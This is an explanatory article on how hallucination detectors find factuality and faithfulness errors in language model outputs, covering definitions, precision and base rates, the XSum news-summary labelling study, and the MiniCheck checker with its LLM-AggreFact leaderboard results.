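# Detecting factuality errors and faithfulness errors in the outputs of language models

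## The two kinds of error and how a detector is judged

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting which fragment is likely to come next, using patterns learned from a very large body of text. People use these models to summarise documents, answer questions and draft advice. Because the output reads fluently whether or not it is correct, researchers and companies have built detectors, which are programs or procedures that flag statements in the output that are likely to be wrong.

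A language model's output can be wrong in two ways. A factuality error is a statement that is false about the world, regardless of what text the model was given. A faithfulness error is a statement that contradicts the source or has no support in it, even if the statement is true. The source is the text the model was given and should follow, such as a news article, a patient record or a set of search results. Most detectors work on claims, which are single checkable statements taken from a longer output. Factuality is judged against the world and faithfulness against the source, so a claim can pass one test and fail the other.

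### One patient note, four outcomes

Suppose a doctor asks a model to summarise a patient note containing the entry "metformin 500 mg twice daily". Metformin is a common drug for type 2 diabetes. A statement in the summary can fall into one of four categories.

| Statement in the summary | Circumstances | Compared with the note | Compared with the world |
|---|---|---|---|
| The patient takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. | The note is current. | Supported | True |
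| Metformin is often the first drug prescribed for type 2 diabetes. | The note contains no such remark. | Unsupported | True |
| The patient takes metformin 500 mg twice daily. | The doctor stopped the drug last month and nobody updated the note. | Supported | False |
| The patient takes metformin 1,000 mg twice daily. | The patient takes 500 mg, as in the note. | Contradicted | False |

The general remark about metformin is true, but the note doesn't support it. It may be harmless, although a colleague who reads the summary could think the doctor recorded it. The outdated dose is wrong but matches the note, so comparing the summary with the note won't expose the mistake.

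The invented dose of 1,000 mg is both a factuality error and a faithfulness error, and a quick check of the note reveals it. A pharmacology handbook would not reveal the error, because 1,000 mg twice daily is an ordinary dose and the handbook has no evidence about what this particular patient takes. Checking factuality therefore requires evidence about the specific facts a claim describes, which is often harder to get than the source.

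Sources also contain plain mistakes. Qi, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Automatic Hallucination Evaluation on Natural Language Generation*, give the example of a news text that misprints the title of Taylor Swift's album *1989* as "1988". A summary that copies the misprint is faithful but false, while one that silently corrects it is true but unfaithful.

Faithfulness errors divide further into intrinsic errors, which misrepresent what is in the source, and extrinsic errors, which add what is not there. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, illustrate both with an article on vaccines. The article gives 2019 as the year the first Ebola vaccine was approved, so a summary that gives 2021 contains an intrinsic error. A summary that adds that China has begun trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article does not mention, contains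 an extrinsic error. The addition may well be correct, and Ji and colleagues grant that such background can make a summary more informative. Users tolerate very little of it in summarisation but rather more in open conversation, where the system also has to keep people engaged.

### The dispute over "hallucination"

Much of the literature uses "hallucination" as its main term, rather than "factuality error" or "faithfulness error", and authors disagree about what it covers. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2024), in *AI Hallucinations*, searched fourteen databases for papers that define the term and found no consistent usage.

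The meaning of "hallucination" varies partly for historical reasons. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), researchers in machine translation first used the word for translations unrelated to the original sentence. Researchers in summarisation then used it for content that the document did not support. Once people began asking models questions without supplying a document, the word came to cover false statements in general. The meaning of "factuality" has been no more consistent. Ji and colleagues point out that some authors measure it against world knowledge, as Maynez and colleagues did in 2020 when they first labelled news summaries for both errors, while others measure it against the source, which makes it the same as faithfulness.

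Many surveys now use "hallucination" as the general term and divide it into two kinds. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, distinguish factuality hallucination, such as crediting Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, from faithfulness hallucination, such as placing the origin of the Nile in "mountain ranges" when the supplied passage gives the Great Lakes region. Faithfulness hallucination also covers answering a question instead of translating it as instructed, and correctly reaching 2x = 8 but then concluding that x = 3. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same division. Other surveys do not separate the two kinds in their definition. Alansari and Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, define the term as fluent content that is "factually inaccurate or unsupported by external evidence".

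In *HalluLens*, a set of tests for language models, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reject both arrangements and separate factuality from hallucination. They define hallucination as output that is inconsistent with either the model's input (intrinsic hallucination) or its training data (extrinsic hallucination). Judging factuality, by contrast, requires an authority outside the model, and that authority changes as the world does. Suppose a model's training text ends in 2023 and a user asks where the latest Summer Olympics took place. The answer "Tokyo" is now false, but it is not a hallucination under this definition because it is consistent with the training data.

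The argument for separating the two problems is that they have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less, even if its knowledge is no better. On short questions drawn from Wikipedia, Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, declined 57% of the time and was wrong in 27% of the answers it attempted. OpenAI's GPT-4o declined 4% of the time and was wrong in 45% of its attempts. Llama therefore had the lower hallucination rate, but GPT-4o answered more of all the questions correctly, 53% against 32%.

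This distinction is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely inspect a model's training data. Bang and colleagues used Wikipedia as a stand-in, and 5% of the claims they examined by hand could not be settled from it. The distinction also does not help someone about to act on the answer, because an outdated dose is dangerous whatever the training data contained. The terms also conflict with older usage. Ji and colleagues' definition makes the true remark about metformin extrinsic, since the note does not contain it. In *HalluLens*, the remark is not extrinsic, because it agrees with the training data, but it seems to count as intrinsic, because that category includes content the input does not support.

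Liu and colleagues suggest stating the reference against which a claim is judged, the part of it that the model could see, and a rule for which reference prevails when references conflict. In their example, a model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked for his address, replies that he is fictional and has none. The reply is an error if the reference is the passage, but correct if the reference is the world. They label each claim true, false or unknown, and count an output as a hallucination only if it contains a false claim. This is narrower than the definition of a faithfulness error, which also includes claims that the source neither supports nor contradicts.

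"Faithful" can also describe an explanation that reflects how a model actually reached its answer, which is different from agreement with a source. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, test this by removing from an exam question the clinical concepts a model cites and checking whether its answer changes. It changed for only 23.3% of the concepts.

### What a detector needs

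Qi and colleagues surveyed 105 automatic methods for evaluating hallucination, including both factuality and faithfulness errors. The most useful way to sort these methods is by the material they require, because that largely determines which kind of error they can find.

One family of detectors needs the source, and its central idea is entailment. A text entails a claim if a reader of the text would conclude that the claim is true. An entailment model takes a text and a claim and typically classifies the claim as entailed by the text, contradicted by it, or left open. A contradicted claim corresponds to an intrinsic error and an open one to an extrinsic error. Some detectors compare the output with the whole source. Others first pick out the relevant passages, or turn the output into questions, answer them from the source and check whether the answers match the output. All of these methods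 look for faithfulness errors, and they treat the source as correct even where it is wrong.

Another family of detectors checks the output against outside evidence. The detector splits the output into claims, as FActScore and SAFE do, then looks each one up in an encyclopedia, a specialist database or a web search and compares it with the results. The comparison is often the same entailment step as before, with the retrieved evidence in place of the source. Such a detector measures agreement with the evidence it found, so its result is only as good a guide to factuality as that evidence. It will also pass a true claim that the source doesn't support, since it never checks the source.

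Factuality errors and faithfulness errors are harder to distinguish in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a search step fetches passages and the model answers from them. The passages are the source, and they may also be the best available evidence about the world, but they can be outdated or off-topic. An answer that follows them closely is faithful but still needs a separate check for truth.

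When no source or outside evidence is available, a detector can put the same question to the model several times and compare the answers. The method assumes that answers based on learned facts stay consistent, while fabricated ones vary. It takes few resources and needs no reference text, but as Qi and colleagues observe, it cannot catch errors that the model repeats confidently and consistently.

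The remaining family uses the model's internal states: the probabilities it assigned to each word, its attention patterns (which parts of the text it weighted most), or its activations (the numbers that pass between its layers as it generates text). A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to separate sound statements from errors. It requires labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which providers of commercial systems often withhold. Qi and colleagues warn that detectors trained on labels from one domain may fail badly in another.

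An LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade another model's output, can belong to more than one of these families. It can check faithfulness if it is given the source, or check claims against search results if it is given those. With neither, it relies on its parametric knowledge, meaning what it has stored from training. This risks circularity, because an error stored in the judge may confirm the same error in the output.

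### Measuring a detector

Most detectors give each claim a score, and the user sets a threshold above which a claim is flagged. Each flagged claim is either a real error or a false alarm, and each unflagged claim is either a sound claim or a missed error. The usual measures of a detector's performance are ratios computed from the counts of these four outcomes.

Sensitivity, also known as recall, is the share of all errors that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of all sound statements that it passes, and the false-positive rate is the share of sound statements that it flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. A detector can have very high sensitivity but low precision. *HalluDetect* (2025) reports that in tests on a legal chatbot, two existing detectors, LettuceDetect and HHEM 2.1, caught 97% and 98% of the errors, but only 31% and 28% of their flags were correct.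 Many of the false alarms were suggestions, questions or common-sense remarks that had no counterpart in the reference text but were not errors.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor guide when errors are rare. If 5% of claims are wrong, a detector that passes every claim is 95% accurate. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging sensitivity and specificity, so the same detector scores 50%, which is chance level. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well a detector ranks claims. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen error above a randomly chosen sound statement, with 0.5 as chance and 1 as perfect separation. Calculating it doesn't require a threshold, and the result doesn't show where to set one.

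These numbers mean little unless we know which error the test labels record. A detector that perfectly checks the four metformin statements against their source would flag the general remark and the invented dose and pass the other two. It would get a perfect score if the labels record faithfulness, but a balanced accuracy of only 50% if they record factuality, because it catches one of the two false statements and passes one of the two true ones. Real outputs do not divide so evenly, but the same detector can still look excellent or worthless depending on the labels.

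### Why most flags can be false

A detector's precision also depends on how common errors are in the material it checks, known as the base rate or prevalence. Suppose 50 of a model's 1,000 claims are wrong, and a detector correctly classifies 78% of the wrong claims and 78% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong claims | 39 | 11 | 50 |
| Sound claims | 209 | 741 | 950 |
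| Total | 248 | 752 | 1,000 |

Only 39 of the 248 flags are correct, about 16%. The detector is far from useless, since the error rate among the claims it passes falls from 5% to about 1.5%. But a reader who follows up the flags will find nothing wrong five times out of six. With 500 wrong claims in the thousand, the same detector would have a precision of 78%. The general formula, with p for the share of claims that are wrong, is:

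precision = (p × sensitivity) / (p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × false-positive rate)

Balanced accuracy does not show how much the false-positive rate matters. A detector with 98% sensitivity and 58% specificity has a balanced accuracy of 78%, and so does one with the two figures reversed. On the same 1,000 claims, about 11% of the first detector's flags would be correct, compared with about 60% of the second's, but the second would miss 21 of the 50 errors.

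So a detector's precision in one setting can't be assumed to hold in another. Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, measured this effect in finance, using a program that scans share-index futures for price jumps and labels them as economic announcements. Its precision averaged 95.5% on two sets of dates where real announcements made up 100% and 82% of the candidates. On a third set, where they made up about 10%, its precision was 18.3%, close to the 17.7% that the formula had predicted.

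Tests of language-model detectors often contain far more errors than ordinary use does. In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested programs that look for fabricated or garbled references in scientific papers, using a collection in which 54% of the entries were bad. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, working without access to a database, caught 84% of the bad entries (its sensitivity) and wrongly flagged 41% of the good ones (its false-positive rate). About 71% of its flags on that collection were therefore correct (its precision). Precision would fall to 4% if only 2% of references were bad, which is a more realistic figure for a submitted paper. Sensitivity and the false-positive rate change less than precision from one collection to another, but they do change, and GPT-5.1's false-positive rate was 48% on a second collection. The ranking of the programs also depended on the definition of a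 bad reference, such as whether it included a real paper cited with the wrong venue.

Whether low precision matters depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a search through 1,161 real peer reviews of scientific papers, in which experts had found 20 errors. A version of the open model Qwen3-32B, trained for the task, caught all 20 but flagged 272 reviews, so about 7% of its flags were correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 caught 17 with a false-positive rate of 0.3%, or three to four false alarms. An editor with time to read 272 reviews would reasonably prefer the Qwen model, while someone who has to act on each flag as it appears would want Claude, despite the three errors it missed.

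## News summaries labelled for both errors

The practice of labelling the same text for both kinds of error took its present form in research on news summaries. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people compare one-sentence summaries first with the article and then with outside evidence. The systems that wrote the summaries are long obsolete, so their error rates are only of historical interest, but the labels are still in use. Researchers still disagree about whether a true statement that the source does not contain is an error.

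### Two rounds of labelling

The articles came from XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC news articles, each paired with a one-sentence summary by the journalist. Maynez and colleagues drew 500 articles at random and gathered five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by different systems. PtGen was a recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, and could also copy words from the article. TConvS2S was a convolutional network, which combines neighbouring words into progressively longer stretches. TranS2S used the transformer design that underlies today's language models. BertS2S was also a transformer, but it started from BERT, a model trained on a large body of general text, whereas the other three systems were trained only on XSum.

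In the first round, three trained annotators read each of the 2,500 summaries beside its article. They marked every stretch of words that the article did not support and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. They did not mark paraphrases or anything a reader could infer from the article. A summary counted as unfaithful only if all three annotators had marked at least one word in common.

The second round tested whether summaries with marked content were true. Maynez and colleagues excluded the journalists' sentences, which they presumed to be true, and the summaries without marks. That left 1,869 of the 2,000 system summaries. (The unanimous rule would have left about 1,530, so a looser rule evidently applied.) Three annotators judged each summary as a whole, using the article, Wikipedia and Google Search. They called it true if they found support for everything in it, and false if any of it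 contradicted the article, so the test still treated the article as an authority.

The table gives the results as percentages of each writer's 500 summaries. The last column again requires all three annotators to agree.

| Writer | Misrepresents the article (intrinsic) | Adds to the article (extrinsic) | Either | Unsupported but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 | 2.6 |
| TConvS2S | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 | 5.4 |
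| TranS2S | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 | 4.6 |
| BertS2S | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 | 7.8 |
| Journalists | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 | presumed true |

Between 73% and 79% of the system summaries had unsupported content, most of it added rather than distorted. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of such content from BertS2S, the best system, was false. In their detailed counts, 64.1% of BertS2S summaries contained an addition and only 6.6% contained one and were true, so just under 90% of the summaries with additions were false. For the four systems together, that share was about 94%.

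These figures somewhat overstate how many individual additions were false, because a single false detail made the whole summary count as false. For example, a fifth system, which Maynez and colleagues left out of the labelling, correctly added the year of the 2016 London mayoral election but named the candidate as "Zac Goldwin", who does not exist, so its summary would count as false.

The faithfulness figures also depend on the counting rule. *TRUE* (2022), which compares detectors on eleven labelled collections, uses a majority vote of the same annotators. By that rule 10.2% of the 2,500 summaries count as faithful, compared with about 23% under the unanimous rule.

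### Why the journalists scored so badly

Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018) introduced XSum in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!* They took the introductory sentence of each BBC article as its "summary" and treated the remaining text as the document. The journalists had not written these sentences as summaries of the text that the annotators read. A journalist who gives a year or a person's office in the opening sentence need not repeat it later. For instance, the opening sentence about the London election included the year 2016, but the rest of the article did not, so the year counted as an extrinsic error.

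The journalists scored worse than BertS2S on faithfulness. Counting every addition as an error would therefore rank BertS2S above the journalists, even though nearly all of its additions were false and theirs were presumably true. The journalists' rate of intrinsic errors was less than half that of any system, which better reflects the difference between them and the systems. Training on articles paired with their opening sentences may have made the systems more prone to adding false details, since it rewarded them for producing details that had no basis in the text they were given.

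The same penalty appears with much newer models. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. It scored them with four claim-by-claim detectors, two of which were FActScore and SAFE. On research papers rewritten for a general audience, the human summaries scored 0.689 when the detectors could consult only the original paper, below all five models (0.724 to 0.752). The human score recovered when the detectors could also search the web. On four other collections, where writers had less reason to add background, human summaries scored higher than the models' even without web search.

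### Two automatic checks

Maynez and colleagues also tried to reproduce the human labels automatically. For their entailment check, they gave the article and the summary to a version of BERT trained on labelled sentence pairs. The summary's score was the probability the model assigned to entailment.

In the question-answering check, one model picks a phrase from the summary and writes a question that the phrase answers. Another model then answers the question from the article alone. If its answer matches the phrase, the check treats the phrase as supported. The score is the share of answers that match. *FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020), which describes a similar check, gives an example of an error caught this way. A summary said that the footballers Dean Marney and Steven Reid might return for a match. The question was who might return with Reid. The summary's answer was Marney, but the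 article's was Ross Wallace, which exposed the error.

Maynez and colleagues compared the scores with the human labels using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. For comparison, they included ROUGE-1, which counts the words a summary shares with the journalist's sentence, and BERTScore, which matches words in the two texts by meaning.

| Automatic score | Correlation with faithfulness | Correlation with factuality |
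|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 0.431 | 0.264 |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.197 | 0.125 |
| BERTScore | 0.190 | 0.116 |
| Question answering | 0.044 | 0.027 |

Entailment was the best of the four, but it correlated much more weakly with factuality than with faithfulness, as expected of a check that uses only the article as evidence. Much of its correlation with factuality probably arose because most unsupported summaries in this collection were also false. The check was crude even as a test of faithfulness. It classified 20% of the journalists' sentences as contradicting their articles, whereas the annotators found misrepresentation in 7.4%. The model was trained on pairs of single sentences, while XSum articles average about 430 words.

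The question-answering scores were almost unrelated to either label. Maynez and colleagues suggest that errors accumulated from one step to the next. The question-generation model was trained on human-written text but had to work with faulty summaries, so it carried invented details into its questions. The question-answering model could then give the expected answer by chance. For example, one summary with unsupported content described a "Star Wars actor James Davis" who had been locked in a caravan. When asked who said he was locked in a caravan, the model found the expected answer, "Davis", in the article. That match confirmed only the surname, and a few such matches are poor evidence that the rest of a one-sentence summary is right.

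Other results suggest that the fault lay partly in the implementation. Durmus and colleagues, using their own labels for 286 XSum summary sentences, found the opposite ranking, with 0.21 for question answering and −0.04 for an older entailment model that tended to approve any sentence sharing many words with the article. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (Wang, Cho and Lewis, 2020) also found that question answering agreed with human judgements better than other automatic measures did. With much larger models, *TRUE* reported AUROCs of 0.779 for entailment and 0.687 for question answering on the labels of Maynez and colleagues. Averaged over nine collections, the two methods were nearly level, at 0.815 and 0.807. Question answering therefore seems particularly weak on very short, heavily reworded summaries. Later researchers trained models such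 as MiniCheck specifically to check claims against documents.

A system can also score highly on entailment without summarising anything. An article always entails its own first sentence, so copying that sentence should give a nearly perfect score. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommend pairing entailment with a comparison to a human summary. This would help detect such copying on XSum, where Narayan and colleagues found that copying the first sentence of the remaining text scored only 16.3 on ROUGE-1, while BertS2S scored 38.4 on the 500 labelled articles.

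The entailment score was still somewhat useful. When Maynez and colleagues used it to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% of BertS2S's. The share that were faithful or true rose from 34.7% to 38.6%, but ROUGE-1 fell to 35.9.

### Telling true additions from false ones

Neither check distinguishes a journalist's background knowledge from a system's invention. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual!*, built a detector that does. It classifies individual entities (names, places, dates and numbers) rather than whole summaries. To train and test it, they labelled 2,838 entities in 800 XSum summaries by BART, a newer pretrained system. About 68% of the entities had support in the article, 441 were true additions, and 421 were false additions, including any that nobody could confirm or refute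 online. The remaining 55 misrepresented the article, and Cao and colleagues set them aside.

About half of BART's additions were therefore true, compared with roughly a tenth for BertS2S. The two figures are not directly comparable, because labelling each entity separately keeps a false detail from counting against the true ones beside it.

The detector blanks out an entity and obtains two probabilities for it. One model sees only the rest of the summary and supplies the prior probability. Another sees the article as well and supplies the posterior probability. With e for the entity, c for the rest of the summary and S for the article:

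prior = P(e | c)

posterior = P(e | c, S)

If the entity has several words, the model multiplies the probabilities of each word given the ones before it. The method assumes that the article will provide little extra evidence for a false entity, so the entity's probability will barely change.

This can work for facts that the article never states. One article refers only to a "Mr Juncker" speaking to the European Parliament, and BART's summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker". A model that has learned who he is from other BBC articles should assign the title and first name a much higher probability when given the article about the speech than without it. An article about the anniversary of a siege in Sydney should lend little support to BART's "Waverley cafe", since the siege took place at the Lindt Cafe. The average posterior probability was 0.76 for supported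 entities, 0.60 for true additions and 0.13 for false ones.

The detector classifies an entity by its two probabilities and whether it appears in the article. It finds the 20 labelled entities with the most similar values and takes the majority label. It correctly classified 91% of test entities as true or false, compared with 86% for the best of five alternatives in the 2022 version of the paper and 81% for a simple rule that marks an entity false whenever it is missing from the article. The probabilities added almost nothing in deciding whether the article supported an entity, where the detector was right 93.1% of the time and the simple rule 92.9%.

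The 91% is only about six points higher than the score for calling every entity true, which is about 85%. When the detector had to sort entities into supported entities, true additions and false additions, it caught 56% of the false additions and was right 71% of the time when it flagged one.

The detector also depends on what its models learned in training. When Cao and colleagues trained another model on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it gave low probabilities to many true additions that the BBC-trained model had rated as probable. The BBC-trained model had evidently learned those facts from XSum, whose articles date from 2010 to 2017. A detector trained on those articles could still label "European Commission President" as true in a summary of a 2020 article about Juncker, who left the post in 2019.

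### Must a summary keep to its source?

Maynez and colleagues noted that researchers had not reached a consensus on this question. They thought additions were acceptable if they were true and made the summary better. A good sports report draws on knowledge of the game, and a summary for a particular audience may need explanations that the article lacks. Cao and colleagues agreed, arguing that details such as the office Juncker held help readers understand a summary.

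*TRUE* cites Maynez and colleagues but adopts the opposite rule, that a text must be faithful to its source whether or not its additions are true. The stated reason is that this makes the task better defined, since judgements about the real world depend on a person's knowledge, values and beliefs. The 2020 labels do not support this reason for ordinary news, because annotators agreed more on whether summaries were true than on which words lacked support. Their Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.88 to 0.91 for truth and 0.67 to 0.73 for unsupported words.

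A better argument for the strict rule is that checking an addition takes evidence the user may not have, and a reader cannot tell which details came from the source. The rule also flagged few true summaries from the systems of 2020, because at most 7.8% of any system's summaries were unsupported but true. It flags more true content with a system like BART, where half of what a strict detector marks as an addition may be correct.

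The person who requests a summary can settle much of the dispute in advance by saying whether the model may add information. In four of their five tasks, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues told the models not to add any, but for summaries of research papers they invited explanations of technical terms. An explanation that the source does not support breaks the instructions in those four tasks but follows them in the research-paper task, so it cannot have the same label in both.

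*Thomson* (2026), on the continual training of frontier models, includes a 1,250-item test based on the labels from 2020, which requires only a verdict on whether the article directly supports the summary. *Evaluating LLMs' Assessment of Mixed-Context Hallucination Through the Lens of Summarization* (2025) instead has LLM judges give separate verdicts on faithfulness and factuality, so it also tests how the judges handle summaries that add true information not found in the article.

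## MiniCheck: a small model that checks claims against a document

The entailment model that Maynez and colleagues tried on news summaries was trained on pairs of single sentences, and it performed poorly on whole articles. In *MiniCheck*, Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) trained a small model to compare a claim with a document. On average, it performed nearly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4 at about 1/400 of the cost. Researchers still use LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark they assembled to test it, to rank such detectors. They also argued that detecting factuality errors and faithfulness errors relies on this same comparison.

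### The task and the earlier models

MiniCheck is a function of a document D and a claim c, where the claim is usually one sentence of a model's output:

M(D, c) = 1 if D supports c, otherwise 0

Internally the model produces a score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 counts as support. If there are several documents, MiniCheck compares the claim with each one and keeps the highest result:

verdict(c) = the maximum of M(D₁, c), M(D₂, c), ...

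A claim therefore passes if any one document supports it. A claim gets 0 whether the documents contradict it or never mention it, so the verdict does not distinguish intrinsic from extrinsic errors.

Two earlier detectors worked in a similar way. SummaC (Laban et al., 2022) splits the source into sentences or paragraphs, scores the claim against each piece with an entailment model and keeps the highest score. A variant feeds all the scores into a small trained layer instead. AlignScore (Zha et al., 2023) splits the source into pieces of about 350 words and scores the claim against each with a model trained on 4.7 million examples from seven kinds of language task.

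According to Tang and colleagues, such detectors had trouble with sentences containing several facts and with evidence spread over several sentences. In their example, from an interview about airlines, one speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will call weather and labour problems factors outside their control. Another, Trippler, answers: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." A model wrote in its summary that some airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree.

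That sentence contains four facts, because the airlines' view and the experts' disagreement each apply to both weather and labour. The interview supports all of them except that experts disagree about the weather, since Trippler accepts that excuse. To catch the error, a detector must check weather and labour separately and interpret Trippler's reply in light of Lin's remark.

### Making examples by removing a sentence

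People had labelled too few real errors to train a model on, so Tang and colleagues made artificial examples with the help of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. One of their two methods starts from a claim and produces documents. They took about 400 claims from Wikipedia, including one that over 5,000 members of a migrant caravan were staying at the Tijuana Stadium, which had a capacity of 3,000. The procedure has five steps:

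1. GPT-3.5 splits the claim into its separate facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For the capacity, one sentence says that the stadium used to hold 1,500 people and the other that renovations doubled this.
3. GPT-4 writes a document containing all of these sentences, which therefore supports the claim.
4. GPT-4 writes another document with one sentence left out. Without the renovations, a reader can no longer work out the figure of 3,000.
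5. The facts are recombined into every possible shorter claim, and each combination gets its own label for each document.

| Claim | Full document | Document without the renovations |
|---|---|---|
| Over 5,000 caravan members were staying at the stadium. | Supported | Supported |
| The stadium has a capacity of 3,000. | Supported | Unsupported |
| Both statements in one sentence | Supported | Unsupported |

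The training data thus contains very similar documents with opposite labels, so the model cannot do well by matching words or by checking only part of a claim. Removing a sentence does not always remove the support, because other sentences may supply the same information. Tang and colleagues therefore used GPT-4 to label the shortened documents, and discarded the 53% labeled as still supporting the claim.

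The other method starts from a document, so that the model also trains on text written by people. Tang and colleagues divided each of about 300 news articles into three parts and had GPT-4 summarise each part in a sentence. They then deleted the sentences of a part one at a time and had GPT-4 check which facts in the summary the shortened part still supported. If any fact was no longer supported, they used the summary as an example of an unsupported claim. They also paired each summary with the other two parts of the article, which might repeat some of its facts in different words.

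Each method supplied 7,000 examples. Tang and colleagues added 21,000 that earlier models had got wrong from ANLI, a collection of entailment examples. They used all 35,000 to train Flan-T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns).

The model was much less accurate without the artificial examples. Trained on the ANLI examples alone, it had an average balanced accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 74.7% for the full mixture. Adding only one type of artificial example raised it to between 71.5% and 72.7%. The artificial examples helped even though many of their labels were wrong. When three of the researchers checked 80 examples by hand, they agreed with 80% of the labels from the first method and 78% from the second. Some of the disputed cases were matters of judgement, such as whether a couple who lived in a town after their wedding had also married there.

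### Results on LLM-AggreFact

LLM-AggreFact originally combined ten collections of claims that people had checked against documents. Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for all ten, because someone using a detector on new material has no labels for adjusting the threshold. MiniCheck averaged 74.7%, GPT-4 75.3%, AlignScore 70.4% and the better version of SummaC 67.9%. Checking the 13,000 test claims cost $107 with GPT-4 and about $0.24 with MiniCheck, based on the price of renting a graphics processor (GPU).

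Cost matters because a detector may run many times for each answer. *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, a post by the maintainers of LLM-AggreFact, estimates that checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost over ten times as much as producing it.

The maintainers later added an eleventh collection, RAGTruth. The table compares the 2024 results with those of the six systems with the highest published averages in mid-November 2026, as recorded by Hobbs and Hinson (2026) in *GauntletScore*. All figures are balanced accuracies in per cent.

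| Collection | Claims and documents | MiniCheck, 2024 | GPT-4, 2024 | Six leaders, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | News summaries of several sentences | 69.9 | 66.7 | 63.9–67.8 |
| AggreFact-XSum | One-sentence news summaries | 74.3 | 76.5 | 75.5–78.6 |
| TofuEval-MediaSum | Summaries of interviews | 73.6 | 71.4 | 72.4–75.3 |
| TofuEval-MeetingBank | Summaries of council meetings | 77.3 | 79.9 | 79.7–83.7 |
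| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences and the pages they cite | 72.2 | 80.4 | 82.7–87.1 |
| REVEAL | Steps in a model's reasoning and Wikipedia passages | 86.2 | 87.8 | 88.6–91.6 |
| ClaimVerify | Search engines' answers and the pages they cite | 74.6 | 67.6 | 71.4–78.6 |
| FactCheck-GPT | Single facts from models' answers and retrieved pages | 74.7 | 79.9 | 77.0–80.8 |
| ExpertQA | Answers to experts' questions and cited or retrieved pages | 59.0 | 59.2 | 59.0–60.6 |
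| LFQA | Long answers and retrieved pages | 85.2 | 83.1 | 82.7–89.2 |
| RAGTruth | RAG and other outputs based on supplied text | – | – | 87.0–90.5 |

MiniCheck matched GPT-4 on average, but GPT-4 scored eight points higher on Wikipedia citations and MiniCheck scored seven points higher on search engines' answers. MiniCheck's scores ranged from 59.0% on ExpertQA, not far above chance, to 86.2% on REVEAL. If a user's documents resemble one of these datasets, MiniCheck's score on that dataset is more informative than its average.

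Splitting sentences into separate facts before checking them did not help. GPT-4's average rose by 0.3 points and MiniCheck's fell by 1.4, while splitting required two to four times as many checks. In this test, a sentence passed only if all its facts passed, so one wrongly rejected fact caused the whole sentence to fail. Splitting can still show a reader which part of a sentence is wrong. In *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B*, the documentation for a larger successor to MiniCheck, Bespoke Labs tells users to divide longer passages into sentences before checking them.

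### The leaderboard in 2026

The successor has 7 billion parameters and was trained on the same mix of 21,000 existing and 14,000 artificial examples, except that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B wrote the artificial ones. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck* reports an average of 77.4% for this model. By November 2026 the highest published average was 79.5%, from nimble-v4-max, a 27-billion-parameter model also made by Bespoke Labs. The top five models were all "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text.

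Progress since 2024 has been modest. Without RAGTruth, which is fairly easy for most detectors, nimble-v4-max averages 78.4%, less than four points above the original MiniCheck. Its largest gain is on WiCE. None of the six leaders matches MiniCheck's 2024 score on AggreFact-CNN, but its test set has only 57 unsupported claims, so a few verdicts can shift the score by several points.

Hobbs and Hinson sell a system that combines the verdicts of three models. It averaged 79.51%, with a 95% interval of 78.47 to 80.53, which includes the scores of nimble-v4-max and the next three systems. Hobbs and Hinson also point out that the test labels are public, so any of the models may have seen them in training.

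Models with similar average accuracy can make different kinds of mistake. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (Do Rosario and Atef, 2026) compared Jev, a commercial decision model, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on 495 claims from LLM-AggreFact. Their balanced accuracies were 73.3% and 73.8%, a difference well within the margin of error, and Jev cost 187 times less. But Jev accepted 23.2% of the unsupported claims, compared with 14.1% for GPT-6 Astra. Someone who needs to keep unsupported statements out of a document would have good reason to pay for GPT-6 Astra.

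False alarms are common too. On RAGTruth, where only 8% of the claims are unsupported, one of the models in Hobbs and Hinson's system had a balanced accuracy of 85.8% when used alone, but only about 48% of the claims it flagged were actually unsupported.

### Errors in the labels

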